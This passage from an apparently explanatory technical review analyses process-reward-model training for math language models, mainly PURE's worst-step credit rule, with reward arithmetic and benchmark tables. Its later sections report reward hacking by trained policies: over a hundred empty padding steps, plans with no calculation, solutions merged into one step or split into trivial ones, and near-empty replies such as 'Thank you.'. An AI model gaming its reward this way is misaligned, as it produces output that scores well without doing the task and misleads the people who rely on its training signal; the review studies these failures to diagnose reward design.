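The first part, $A_i^{\text{check}}$, is the RLOO advantage computed from the checker's rewards. In the second part, $R_{i,t}$ is the min-form return of token t, and N is the maximum response length, 8,192 tokens. The term after the minus sign is a baseline computed from the other responses' token returns.

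In a group with two right answers out of eight, the checked part of the advantage is 0.86 for a right response and −0.29 for a wrong one. With a step baseline close to zero, a wrong response whose worst step scores −0.5 has an advantage of about −0.79 up to that step and −0.29 after it. If the PRM fails to detect the mistake and the worst score is 0.3, the two parts nearly cancel up to the worst step, so the wrong response isn't penalized for those steps. A right response whose worst step scores −0.5 still has an advantage of about 0.36 up to that step.

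The step baseline is close to zero for most responses because the formula divides by the maximum length instead of the actual length. For example, if the other seven responses each have 800 tokens with a return of −0.5 per token, the returns sum to −400 per response. Dividing by 8,192 gives a baseline of −0.049, about a tenth of the typical return. If all eight responses have the same worst score, comparing them should give no learning signal from the step scores, yet PURE still makes all eight less likely. A baseline does not change the expected update, so the result is extra noise rather than a systematic error. Cheng and colleagues divide by the maximum length to avoid a bias related to response length.

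The weak baseline may explain why REINFORCE++, whose formula in the paper has no baseline, performed similarly to the other estimators for about 150 steps. Its training curves then showed a spike at around step 220. PPO's estimator, which uses a second trained network, was slightly steadier near the end but took about 30% more time per update, and the team chose RLOO.

An alternative baseline, which subtracted the average transformed reward per step in the other responses from each step's reward, failed because it could favour responses with fewer steps. Suppose the other responses have six steps and a total of 0.6, so the average is 0.1. A three-step response with the same total then has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 at its first step, while a nine-step response has 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. According to the team's training notes, *Logs of PURE*, this baseline drove the model towards answers consisting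 of one very long step. By the same arithmetic, the bias reverses when the average is negative, so the pressure towards fewer steps would begin only once typical worst scores rise above zero.

### The reward model

The PRM in PURE started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model that also served as one of the three policies. Cheng and colleagues replaced its final layer with a small classifier. They first trained only this new layer on the human labels in PRM800K, for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, then trained the whole network for one pass at 10⁻⁶.

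The model's release page, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, describes how the PRM was trained and how it scores solutions. The team counted neutral labels as positive, so the PRM learned to accept steps that are valid but unhelpful. The team also removed problems that appear in the MATH test set. To score a solution, the code splits it at blank lines and computes, for each step, the probability p that the step is right minus the probability that it is wrong, which is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Scores therefore run from −1 to 1, and a step with a positive score counts as correct.

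PURE depends on this signed scale. The scores 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 become 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 when converted to probabilities. The minimum is then 0.25, so every step of the wrong solution gets a positive return before the baseline is subtracted. Using an ordinary PRM with scores from 0 to 1 in PURE without rescaling them therefore changes the training signal.

The PRM did well for its time at judging finished answers. Cheng and colleagues used it to choose among 1,024 answers per question, with the same soft minimum as in training. It reached 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote, and 91.6% on GSM8K, compared with 89.7%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first mistake in a solution, it averaged 57.5 out of 100, one point above the best earlier result. But it scored only 48.4 and 45.9 on the two olympiad-level subsets, so on hard problems the lowest-scoring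 step will often not be the real mistake. On PRMBench, which tests finer-grained error detection, it scored 70.2 for soundness but only 52.2 for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular steps.

The release page also includes a sample solution that shows how much the min-form depends on the PRM. In the problem, neighbours put 18 pink flamingos on a lawn, repaint a third of them white and later add 18 more pink ones. The question is how many more pink flamingos than white ones there are, and the correct answer is 30 − 6 = 24. The solution counts the repainted birds as both pink and white in its second step, so its final answer is 30. The PRM scores the four steps 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08, so the second step passes as correct even though it contains the original mistake.

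Summed returns for this solution are 1.00, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.08. PURE's formula gives about −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 and 0.01. It removes the large reward for a wrong solution but imposes almost no penalty, because the PRM's scores barely reflect the mistake.

### Credit after the worst step

PURE's returns do not quite match its objective. The standard policy gradient for the expected minimum would give every step the minimum as its return, including the steps after the worst one. It could also subtract any value fixed before the step, such as the lowest score so far. The return would then measure how much the step and its successors lower the running minimum, so it would be zero after the worst step, as in PURE. But each step up to the worst one would get r_w minus the lowest score before it, while PURE gives it r_w.

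This mismatch matters most in solutions without a negative score. Suppose the first two steps score 0.9 and 0.5, and the model is about to write its last step. The table compares a strong and a weak last step, both for this solution and for one that already contains a mistake.

| Scores so far | Last step's score | Change in the minimum | PURE's return for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
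| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9, −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

After a mistake, PURE favours the better last step, though it exaggerates the difference sixfold. In the solution without a mistake, it favours the worse one. The worse step gets a return of 0.4 because it is the new minimum and the minimum is positive, while the better step gets 0. With the soft minimum at T = 0.1, the returns are about 0.29 and 0.02, so the reversal is smaller but remains. The step baseline cannot correct this because it comes from the other responses and is the same in both cases.

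These figures follow from the published formulas, but Cheng and colleagues don't discuss this case. The first two steps get a slightly higher return when the last step is strong, and a reward for a correct final answer also favours the strong step if it makes a right answer more likely. If training uses only step scores, however, the reversal would affect every solution in which the PRM considers all steps correct, and such solutions should become more common as the policy improves.

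### The incentive to say little

Under an exact minimum, adding a step can lower a solution's value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. This removes the reward for padding, but it also makes short responses safer. If a harmless single line scores 0.9 and a full solution's worst step scores 0.4, the single line is worth 0.5 more. The step scores don't require the model to reach an answer.

PRM errors strengthen the incentive. Suppose the PRM has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving each sound step a negative score. The chance of a negative minimum is then 14% for a correct three-step solution and 46% for a correct twelve-step one. Under the min-form, a single wrong negative score can set the return of every step up to that point, whereas it would hardly matter in a sum over twelve steps. The policy can reduce the risk by leaving out steps or merging them, since it decides where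 to put the blank lines that separate steps.

A reward for right answers counters this incentive only if it is large enough. If every problem had a checked answer, the full solution in this example would need a success rate above 50% to earn more than the single line. In PURE's main combined runs, only 800 of the 8,000 problems had checked answers. Unless the policy learns which problems these are, a right answer adds 0.1 to the reward on average, so a harmless line earns more than any solution whose worst step scores more than 0.1 below it.

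Cheng and colleagues report that the combined runs remained stable, although by this reasoning they should have drifted towards near-empty replies, as the runs on step scores alone eventually did. Near-empty replies earn the highest reward by the same arithmetic, but training can reinforce one only after the policy samples it. On the problems with checked answers, such replies also get no reward for correctness.

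### Padding the soft minimum

With T at 0.1 instead of 0, PURE regains a small incentive to pad. The total of the transformed rewards is a weighted average, and adding a step that scores above an average of this kind always raises it. Take a solution whose only weak step scores 0.6, followed by twenty filler steps at 0.95. Each filler step has e^(−3.5) ≈ 0.03 times the weight of the weak step, so the twenty together have 0.60 times its weight, and the total is

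$$\frac{0.6 + 0.60 \times 0.95}{1 + 0.60} \approx 0.73$$

The first filler step has a return of about 0.36, compared with zero under an exact minimum. This gain is still modest because the total can never exceed 0.95, whereas the same twenty steps would add 19 to a summed return.

Filler also cannot hide a clear mistake. Next to a step scored −0.5, a filler step at 0.95 has a relative weight of e^(−14.5), or about one in two million, so even twenty of them have no measurable effect. Filler outweighs the worst step only when the number of filler steps exceeds exp(gap/T). For the gap of 0.35 in the example, that takes 34 steps at T = 0.1, two at T = 1 and more than 10¹⁵ at T = 0.01. A lower temperature would close the loophole, but it would also make the last-step reversal sharper.

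### The product as an alternative

Multiplying the step scores is the other common way to judge a finished solution. In a blog post that preceded the paper, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected this method because a product cannot handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero when a solution has many steps.

The first problem does occur on PURE's scale, where two mistakes scored −0.5 multiply to +0.25. But it arises because the scale allows negative scores, not because the scores are multiplied. Lightman and colleagues multiplied probabilities, which are never negative, and each PURE score r can be converted back to a probability with (1 + r)/2.

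The second objection is stronger. If each step is 95% likely to be right, the product is 0.95 for one step and 0.36 for twenty, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. The product favours short answers, just as summed negative scores do, because its logarithm is a sum of terms that are zero or negative. With the minimum, an extra step lowers the result only if it scores below all the others.

Unlike the minimum, the product of the step probabilities rises when any step improves. If three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, improving the last one to 0.9 raises the product from 0.32 to 0.49 but leaves the minimum at 0.6. A policy trained on the minimum therefore gets little signal for repairing any mistake except the worst one, even though the PRM has scored them all. *PRPO* (2026), which proposes another way to use step scores, classes PURE as step-level credit assignment, as distinct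 from methods that give each response a single reward. At a low temperature, PURE differs little from those methods, because it usually keeps only the lowest of a dozen step scores and its position in the solution.

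## Training runs that compare summed, bounded and worst-step rewards

Two teams have compared step-reward formulas by training the same starting models with each one. In both studies, summing raw step scores could ruin a model within the first pass through the training problems, and limiting the return prevented this early collapse. It is less clear whether step rewards improve a model more than checked answers alone, because most of the gains are small and neither team reports repeated runs.

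### Summed and bounded rewards in 2024

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. They initialized their PRM from the same model and trained it on hard labels of the Math-Shepherd type, with the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the completer. Every trained model in the table received a reward for correct answers, and the first column shows what the team added to that reward. Training lasted five epochs (passes through the questions) unless the table gives another number.

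| Added to the answer reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Nothing | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Summed step scores, 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Normalised step scores, 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised step scores, 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
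| Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

For sampled accuracy, the model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities.

One epoch of training on summed step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its starting level, while responses grew longer and contained more steps. Normalising the scores only delayed the fall. Clip and Delta, which limit how much the step scores can add to the return, both kept training stable. The outcome reward model made no difference, presumably because it only estimates what the checker measures exactly.

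The best combination beat the answer reward alone by 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of the 5,000 questions in the MATH test set. A difference of this size has a standard error of up to about 0.9 points from the choice of test questions alone. Increasing the batch from one to eight responses for each of 1,024 questions had a larger effect, raising greedy accuracy with the answer reward alone from 29.12% to 30.58%.

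Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models. The next table gives accuracy on MATH with the answer reward alone and with Clip and Delta step rewards added.

| Model (Instruct versions) | Greedy, answers only | Greedy, with step rewards | Sampled, answers only | Sampled, with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
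| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

The average gain is about 0.4 points in greedy accuracy and 1.2 points in sampled accuracy. Sampled accuracy rose for all six models, which is better evidence than any single row. Clip may explain the larger gain in sampled accuracy, because it can only discourage low-scoring steps, and a model is more likely to write such steps when it samples at random. On its own, Clip gave the highest sampled accuracy in the first table but slightly lower greedy accuracy than the answer reward alone.

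Gao and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, with greedy accuracy on Qwen2-Math-7B as the only exception, but their detailed results also show a slight fall for Qwen2-7B in the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, from 83.40% to 83.22%. They give one result per setting, without error bars. A run on a small model took about eight hours on 32 H100 processors, so repeating every setting several times would have been expensive.

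### How the PURE team set up its runs

Cheng and colleagues trained three open models: the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the mathematics models Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The training set had about 8,000 problems from the three hardest of MATH's five levels. Each update used eight responses to each of 64 problems, so one pass through the data took about 125 updates. The mathematics models trained for 500 updates and Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000.

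The team trained each model under three reward settings. One used PURE's step rewards alone, without known answers. Another used checked answers alone, for all 8,000 problems. The mixed setting used step rewards on every problem and checked answers on a random tenth of them, about 800. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ in the two settings with checked answers and half that with step rewards alone, so those two groups differ in more than their rewards.

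### When training collapsed

The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed step scores instead of the min-form, once with step scores alone and once in the mixed setting. Both runs collapsed at about update 25, after only 1,600 problems. According to *Logs of PURE*, the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30% by update 80. By update 300, the step rewards had risen while the share of right answers approached zero.

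With the min-form, the run on step scores alone lasted until about update 270, more than two passes through the data. Then the PRM's rewards went up and right answers became much rarer, which was the same pattern as before. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments with step scores alone and consider it inevitable with current PRMs. *PRPO* describes a similar risk, in which low rewards early in a response can lead a policy to end its outputs too soon.

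The problem was visible in the share of correct answers, which the team logged during these runs but did not use for training. It was not visible in the PRM's own scores, which were rising. Anyone who trained this way on problems without known answers would need another signal to decide when to stop.

Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept the min-form run stable for all 500 updates. But when the team doubled the step rewards in a Qwen2.5-7B run that also used checked answers, training collapsed at update 365.

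### Summed rewards with every answer known

The collapse at update 25 is strong evidence against summing step scores when few or no answers are known. The training notes describe another run, which the paper does not report, that used checked answers for all 8,000 problems instead of 800. In that run, summed step scores trained stably and reached an average of 51.2%. The min-form run with all 8,000 answers reached 50.9%, so the minimum had no visible advantage over the sum when every answer was known.

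This run also complicates the comparison with Gao and colleagues' 2024 runs, where summed rewards failed even though every problem had a checked answer and a right answer had a weight of 5. The scale of the step scores may be part of the reason. In the 2024 runs every extra step added to the total reward, while on PURE's signed scale a step that the PRM judges wrong lowers it. But a filler line that the PRM accepts still raises the total on either scale. The studies also used different PRMs, labels and training algorithms, and neither tested which difference mattered.

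### Is it the minimum or the limit?

PURE both limits the return and bases it on the worst step. Comparing the sum with the minimum cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but the team's test of the soft minimum's temperature T gives a hint. At T = 1, one step's weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another's, so the return is closer to an average than to a minimum, as in the nine-step solution from the previous section.

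A mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1 nevertheless raised the benchmark average from 38.6% to 42.8% within 230 updates. That result shows no collapse like the one in the summed runs, which suggests that limiting the return is much of what prevents it. Delta supports the same conclusion, since it limits the return without giving the worst step a special role.

The higher average at T = 0.1 is weak evidence that focusing on the worst step still helps, but those scores may have come from the main run trained on step rewards alone. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would train one policy on the plain average of the step scores and another on the minimum.

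### Accuracy on five benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues tested their models on five sets of problems. MATH-500 is a sample from the MATH test set, Minerva Math covers university-level science and mathematics, and OlympiadBench collects olympiad problems. AIME24 and AMC23 come from American school competitions. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) lists 500 questions for MATH-500, 272 for Minerva Math, 30 for AIME24 and 40 for AMC23. OlympiadBench's standard set of English text problems has 675 questions, which fits the published percentages.

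The average in the table is recomputed from the five scores. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the percentages into the number of correct answers out of all 1,517 questions.

| Model and reward | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average | Right of 1,517 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 71.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 10.0 | 52.5 | 38.6 | 684 |
| Step rewards | 76.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 788 |
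| Checked answers | 75.6 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 43.8 | 757 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 47.6 | 824 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 700 |
| Step rewards | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 844 |
| Checked answers | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 810 |
| Mixed | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 851 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | 61.4 | 23.5 | 29.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 589 |
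| Step rewards | 75.2 | 26.5 | 36.4 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 718 |
| Checked answers | 74.2 | 27.9 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 40.6 | 715 |
| Mixed | 76.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 744 |

The runs on checked answers help test the code because their scores can be compared with those of SimpleRL-Zoo, an independent project that also trained on checked answers. SimpleRL-Zoo reached 43.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 48.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to the 43.8% and 48.3% in the table.

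For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step rewards alone, the paper reports an average of 49.3% and calls it slightly higher than the 48.3% for checked answers. The five scores actually average 48.3%, so the two settings tie. The mistake goes back to the project's first blog post (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives the same five scores and the same average.

In an average of five benchmarks, one AIME24 question counts as much as about 17 MATH-500 questions, so counting correct answers gives a different result. Training on step rewards alone produced two fewer correct answers on AIME24 than training on checked answers did, but 34 more overall. The lead was 31 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and only three for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The published claim of comparable performance therefore still holds when every question counts equally, and step rewards may have worked somewhat better on the two larger models.

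### The lead of the mixed setting

In the paper's best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% in the mixed setting, five points higher than with checked answers alone. AMC23 accounts for 4.5 of those five points, because the mixed run got 33 of its 40 questions right and the run on checked answers got 24. Without AMC23, the mixed run averages about 46.0% and the run on checked answers about 45.3%.

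The other two models provide better evidence for mixing the rewards. Without AMC23, the mixed setting scores 44.5% against 41.0% for checked answers on Qwen2.5-7B, and 40.4% against 37.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It gets 67 more questions right than checked answers on Qwen2.5-7B, 41 more on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 29 more on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It is ahead on all three models by either measure, though it used a tenth as many known answers.

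On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run trained only on checked answers always had the highest accuracy of the three on its training problems but the lowest on test questions. The mixed setting's better test result therefore did not come from fitting the training problems better. Training on checked answers alone may have produced gains on those 8,000 problems that carried over less well to new ones, but the team's logs do not show whether this explanation is correct.

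### How far to trust the scores

Each accuracy figure in the PURE paper comes from one greedy answer per question. Averages like those above have a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of questions alone, and nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from AIME24 and AMC23. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* averages 32 sampled answers per question on both tests for this reason. More samples reduce the noise from individual answers, but not the error from having only 40 questions in a test.

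The comparison with Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model from another project, also seems to mix two versions of AMC23. The paper lists the model's score as 57.8%, but on a 40-question test, 23 right answers would give 57.5% and 24 would give 60%. The score matches 48 right answers out of 83, so it probably comes from a larger version of the test.

Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 updates and report the best one, without saying how they chose it. If they chose by benchmark score, the reported figures are the highest of several noisy measurements and will tend to be too high. This bias could favour checked answers over step rewards alone, because a 500-update run has ten checkpoints to choose from, while the run on step rewards alone had only about five before it collapsed.

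The paper also gives no results from repeated runs with different random seeds, which is a larger gap. Reinforcement learning amplifies small early differences, because each update changes the responses that the next one learns from. A standard error based on the test questions does not include this variation. The PURE code is public, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later used it with three seeds per setting.

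### How many known answers are enough?

The training notes also compare mixed runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that used different numbers of known answers. The next table adds the run on step rewards alone and lists AMC23 separately from the other benchmarks.

| Training problems | Known answers | Average | AMC23, right of 40 | Other tests, right of 1,477 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 | 48.3 | 24 | 820 |
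| 8,000 | 80 | 48.3 | 26 | 810 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 53.3 | 33 | 818 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 50.9 | 29 | 824 |
| 80,000 | 8,000 | 49.4 | 27 | 792 |

The team concluded that neither more data nor more known answers necessarily gives better results. The average score is higher with 800 known answers than with 80 or 8,000 because of one benchmark, AMC23. On the other benchmarks, the four runs with 8,000 problems score within 14 questions of each other, or about one percentage point, and the run with all answers known is slightly ahead.

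In these runs, known answers did little to raise the best accuracy. Their main benefit was that training could continue without collapsing, which matters a lot in practice. Nothing in the table suggests that 10% is the optimal share of problems with known answers. Using ten times as many problems with the same share did not help, although it is unclear from the notes whether that run trained for longer.

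With all 8,000 answers known, adding min-form step rewards raised the number of right answers from 810 to 853, or 2.8 percentage points. In the 2024 study, Gao and colleagues gained about 0.4 points in greedy accuracy on average when they added bounded step rewards to checked answers. One possible reason for the difference is that PURE's PRM learned from human labels, while the labels in the 2024 study came from final answers, which the answer reward already measures. The starting models also differed, as Gao and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models, at least one of which, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had already had reinforcement learning.

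### Equal accuracy in 30% of the updates

In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that runs with step rewards needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy as runs that used only checked answers. They base this figure on the mathematics models' training curves on MATH-500. A speed-up is plausible because step scores can give the policy a training signal even when all eight responses to a problem are wrong. The speed-up is more impressive for the run that used only step rewards, because its learning rate was half as high.

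The update at which one run catches up with another can't be measured precisely. At an accuracy of about 80%, a score on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, and training on checked answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only 7.6 points in total. Accuracy curves usually flatten towards the end of training, so a difference of one or two points can shift the catch-up point by a hundred updates or more.

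Counting updates also leaves out much of the computation and labeling required. A second network with 7 billion parameters has to read every response, and the PRM depends on the 800,000 human step labels in PRM800K. A team that already has a good PRM could save time, but a team that first had to collect the labels might spend less by obtaining 8,000 answers instead. In their NeurIPS abstract, Cheng and colleagues claim accuracy similar to that of training on checked answers and do not mention the 30% figure.

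## What models wrote when they gamed step rewards

Accuracy and reward curves show when a training run fails, and researchers read the model's responses to find out how. The published transcripts range from responses with over a hundred empty steps to two-word replies. The table sorts the main forms of reward hacking by the part of the training set-up that the model exploited.

| What the model wrote | Main flaw | What stopped it |
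|---|---|---|
| Over a hundred empty steps | Credit rule: every line adds to a sum | A limit on the return |
| A plan without any calculation | Credit rule: planning steps gain most | Min-form credit assignment, at first |
| A whole solution as one step | Baseline: each extra step costs reward | A baseline that ignores the number of steps |
| Trivial arithmetic split into many steps | Step boundary: the model decides what counts as a step | Penalties tied to steps |
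| "Thank you." or nothing at all | PRM blind spot | Checked answers for some problems |
| A second, easier problem after a wrong answer | PRM blind spot | A strict format rule |
| Endless repetition in a response marked correct | Answer checker: it ignores everything but the answer | Nothing the team tried |

Cheng and colleagues show one example of each of three forms of reward hacking. Because researchers pick the clearest examples, a transcript is evidence that a model produced a certain text, but not of how often it did. On frequency, they report only that near-empty replies were the most common form when step scores were the only reward.

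Transcripts alone also can't show that the reward caused the behaviour. Even before reinforcement learning, a model may repeat itself or stop at an outline, and a model damaged by training may write nonsense that earns no reward. The best evidence is a transcript with the score printed next to each step, so readers can check which steps earned a reward.

### Padding

Gao and colleagues published a transcript from a model trained on summed step scores. The problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's first five steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The process reward model (PRM) scored them between 0.93 and 0.98, although none contained any mathematics. Near the end, the steps were single words or symbols. An emoji scored 0.20, "ready" scored 0.12 and "nothing" scored 0.13.

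The return for the response was 146.42. Each step scores at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so, ignoring the KL penalty, the response must have had at least 142 steps.

The PRM gave the empty headings high scores, probably because its training labels recorded only whether a solution could still reach the right answer, and a heading doesn't prevent that. It correctly gave the single words low scores, but its scale runs from 0 to 1, so even a bad step adds to the sum.

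The team noticed the padding because response length and the number of steps rose sharply during training. Clip and Delta stopped it.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives two examples in which the padding is repetition. One problem asks for the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The answer is 81. The model correctly finds that the fifth term is 9, but then writes 9 · 99, starts again and repeats the heading for the sum until only fragments such as "Let9" remain. In the other example, a problem about what the residents of a town own, the model ends up repeating an irrelevant line about the values of a function.

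These transcripts have no step scores, so the fragments could be a symptom of a damaged model. The training curves suggest that the reward played a part, however. In runs with two kinds of PRM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell and a measure of repetition came close to its maximum. The measure counts sequences of n consecutive words or punctuation marks:

$$\text{Repetition-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}}$$

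The score is the higher of the values for n = 2 and n = 3. A ten-word line repeated fifty times scores about 0.98.

*Linking Process to Outcome* proposes a reward of $\log(1 - h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the estimated chance that the solution goes wrong at step t. The policy trained on this reward did not become repetitive, and the paper attributes this to the link between each step's reward and the final outcome. But the reward is also never positive, which by itself removes any gain from adding lines.

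Models can also pad their reasoning without a PRM. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trains models to explain how they read charts, and part of its reward depended on the length of the reasoning. Models responded by writing several identical steps, which could make training collapse permanently. *Chart-RVR* then gave half the length reward at 100 tokens and the full amount only above a higher threshold, so that responses would grow gradually. It also gave no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

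Penalties for repetition can also have loopholes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward subtracts 0.3 if the model reasons in circles without reaching the exact answer and 0.5 if the response lacks a final boxed answer, but the total cannot fall below zero. A circular response with a partial credit of 0.3 therefore already receives zero, and omitting the boxed answer does not lower the reward further.

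### Planning without solving

In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the task is to add the reciprocals of cos² 10°, sin² 20° and sin² 40°, which gives 12. The model wrote seven steps with headings on topics such as converting cotangents to tangents and multiple-angle identities. Under each heading it described what to do, but it never substituted the angles or calculated anything. In the last step it described adding the results to get the final value, but it didn't give one.

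A plan contains few statements that could be false, so a PRM that judges correctness tends to score it highly. Summing the scores then favours the plan over the calculations that follow it, as in the nine-step solution discussed earlier. The team notes that rewarding a pattern isn't always harmful, since backtracking and checking, for example, can improve reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues credit the min-form with preventing this behaviour. But a bare plan can still earn more than a full solution under the min-form, because it may contain no low-scoring step. Min-form training runs that used only step scores eventually produced near-empty replies, which also avoid mistakes but with far less text.

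### One giant step

In another example, triangle PQR has PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32, and the task is to find the length of the median from Q. The median meets PR at a right angle, so its length is √(34² − 16²) = 30. The model stated at the start that the angle is right, but then placed the corners at coordinates that contradict the given lengths and arrived at √545, or about 23.3. The response has many lines of calculation but no blank lines. PURE's code splits steps at blank lines, so the PRM gave the entire solution one score.

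The cause was the rejected baseline mentioned earlier, which can favour responses with fewer steps. For response i with $n_i$ steps, write $r^*_{i,j}$ for the transformed reward of step j. Without discounting, and leaving out the part for checked answers, the advantage at step s is

$$A_{i,s} = \sum_{j=s}^{n_i}\big(r^*_{i,j} - b_i\big), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{l=1}^{n_k} r^*_{k,l}$$

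Here $b_i$ is the average reward per step in the other G − 1 responses. The formula subtracts it once for every remaining step, which gives

$$A_{i,s} = \sum_{j=s}^{n_i} r^*_{i,j} - (n_i - s + 1)\,b_i$$

If $b_i$ is positive, the amount subtracted grows with the number of steps the model goes on to write. Because this amount depends on the model's own output, subtracting it changes the expected update.

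The bias persists after the model has merged all its steps into one. If all the other responses have one step with a reward of 0.6, a two-step response with the same total has an advantage of 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.6 at its first step, so the update discourages the model from using blank lines again.

The team switched to a baseline that subtracts the same amount from every token's return, however many steps the response has. This removes the penalty for extra steps, although the model still controls where each step ends.

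### Splitting and merging steps

*ScalePRM* (2025) documents models that moved these boundaries in both directions. Its PRM is generative, which means that it writes its judgements as text: in the version used for these tests, it comments on each step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The policy, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, marks each step with a pair of tags. One of the reward formulas was

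$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where k of the n steps are correct according to the PRM, and y is 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for a negative one. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which raises the share of correct ones. A problem that took 19 steps at update 80 took 39 at update 270, with basic additions spread over several lines.

The gain per response is small. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds about 0.02 to the reward. But the training algorithm, GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict, these small differences determine the whole update.

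The team could see the problem in its training curves, where reward and step count rose together. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

A second formula, Selective Advantage, updates a step only if the PRM's judgement of it agrees with the direction of the update. Models trained with it also wrote more and more steps, because the PRM detected few of the mistakes in very long solutions. With penalties tied to steps, it became the most accurate of the four, averaging 44.0% across three benchmarks.

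With another reward formula, taken from earlier work, the model merged its entire solution into one step, inside a single pair of tags. The formula gives each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, so each step of a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1 and a correct one-step solution earns 1. *ScalePRM* attributes the merging to this division.

The division can't be the whole explanation, since the ten rewards of 0.1 also add up to 1. The formula subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward before adding up the results. If that average is 0.1, then before scaling, the total at the first step is zero for the ten-step solution and 0.9 for the one-step solution. This is the same bias as in PURE's rejected baseline. The PRM made merging even safer, because it usually marked the first part of the single long step as correct.

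### Near-empty replies

When PURE used step scores alone, the model eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues found that the PRM gave such replies high scores. They attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the question and the text so far. A polite opening would be harmless if a correct solution followed, and the PRM's score cannot take into account whether one does.

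The reward hacking was visible in the team's logs as a falling share of right answers. In the main mixed run, the team prevented it by using checked answers for a tenth of the problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that generative PRMs might also help.

The reading direction is probably only part of the cause. A PRM could account for the end of a response if its input marked the end and its training data included replies that stop too early. PURE's PRM learned from labels marking steps as right or wrong, and "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake. Requiring a final answer in every response would also exclude these replies without the need to know the correct answers, although the model could still add a guess without any reasoning.

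### Answering a different problem

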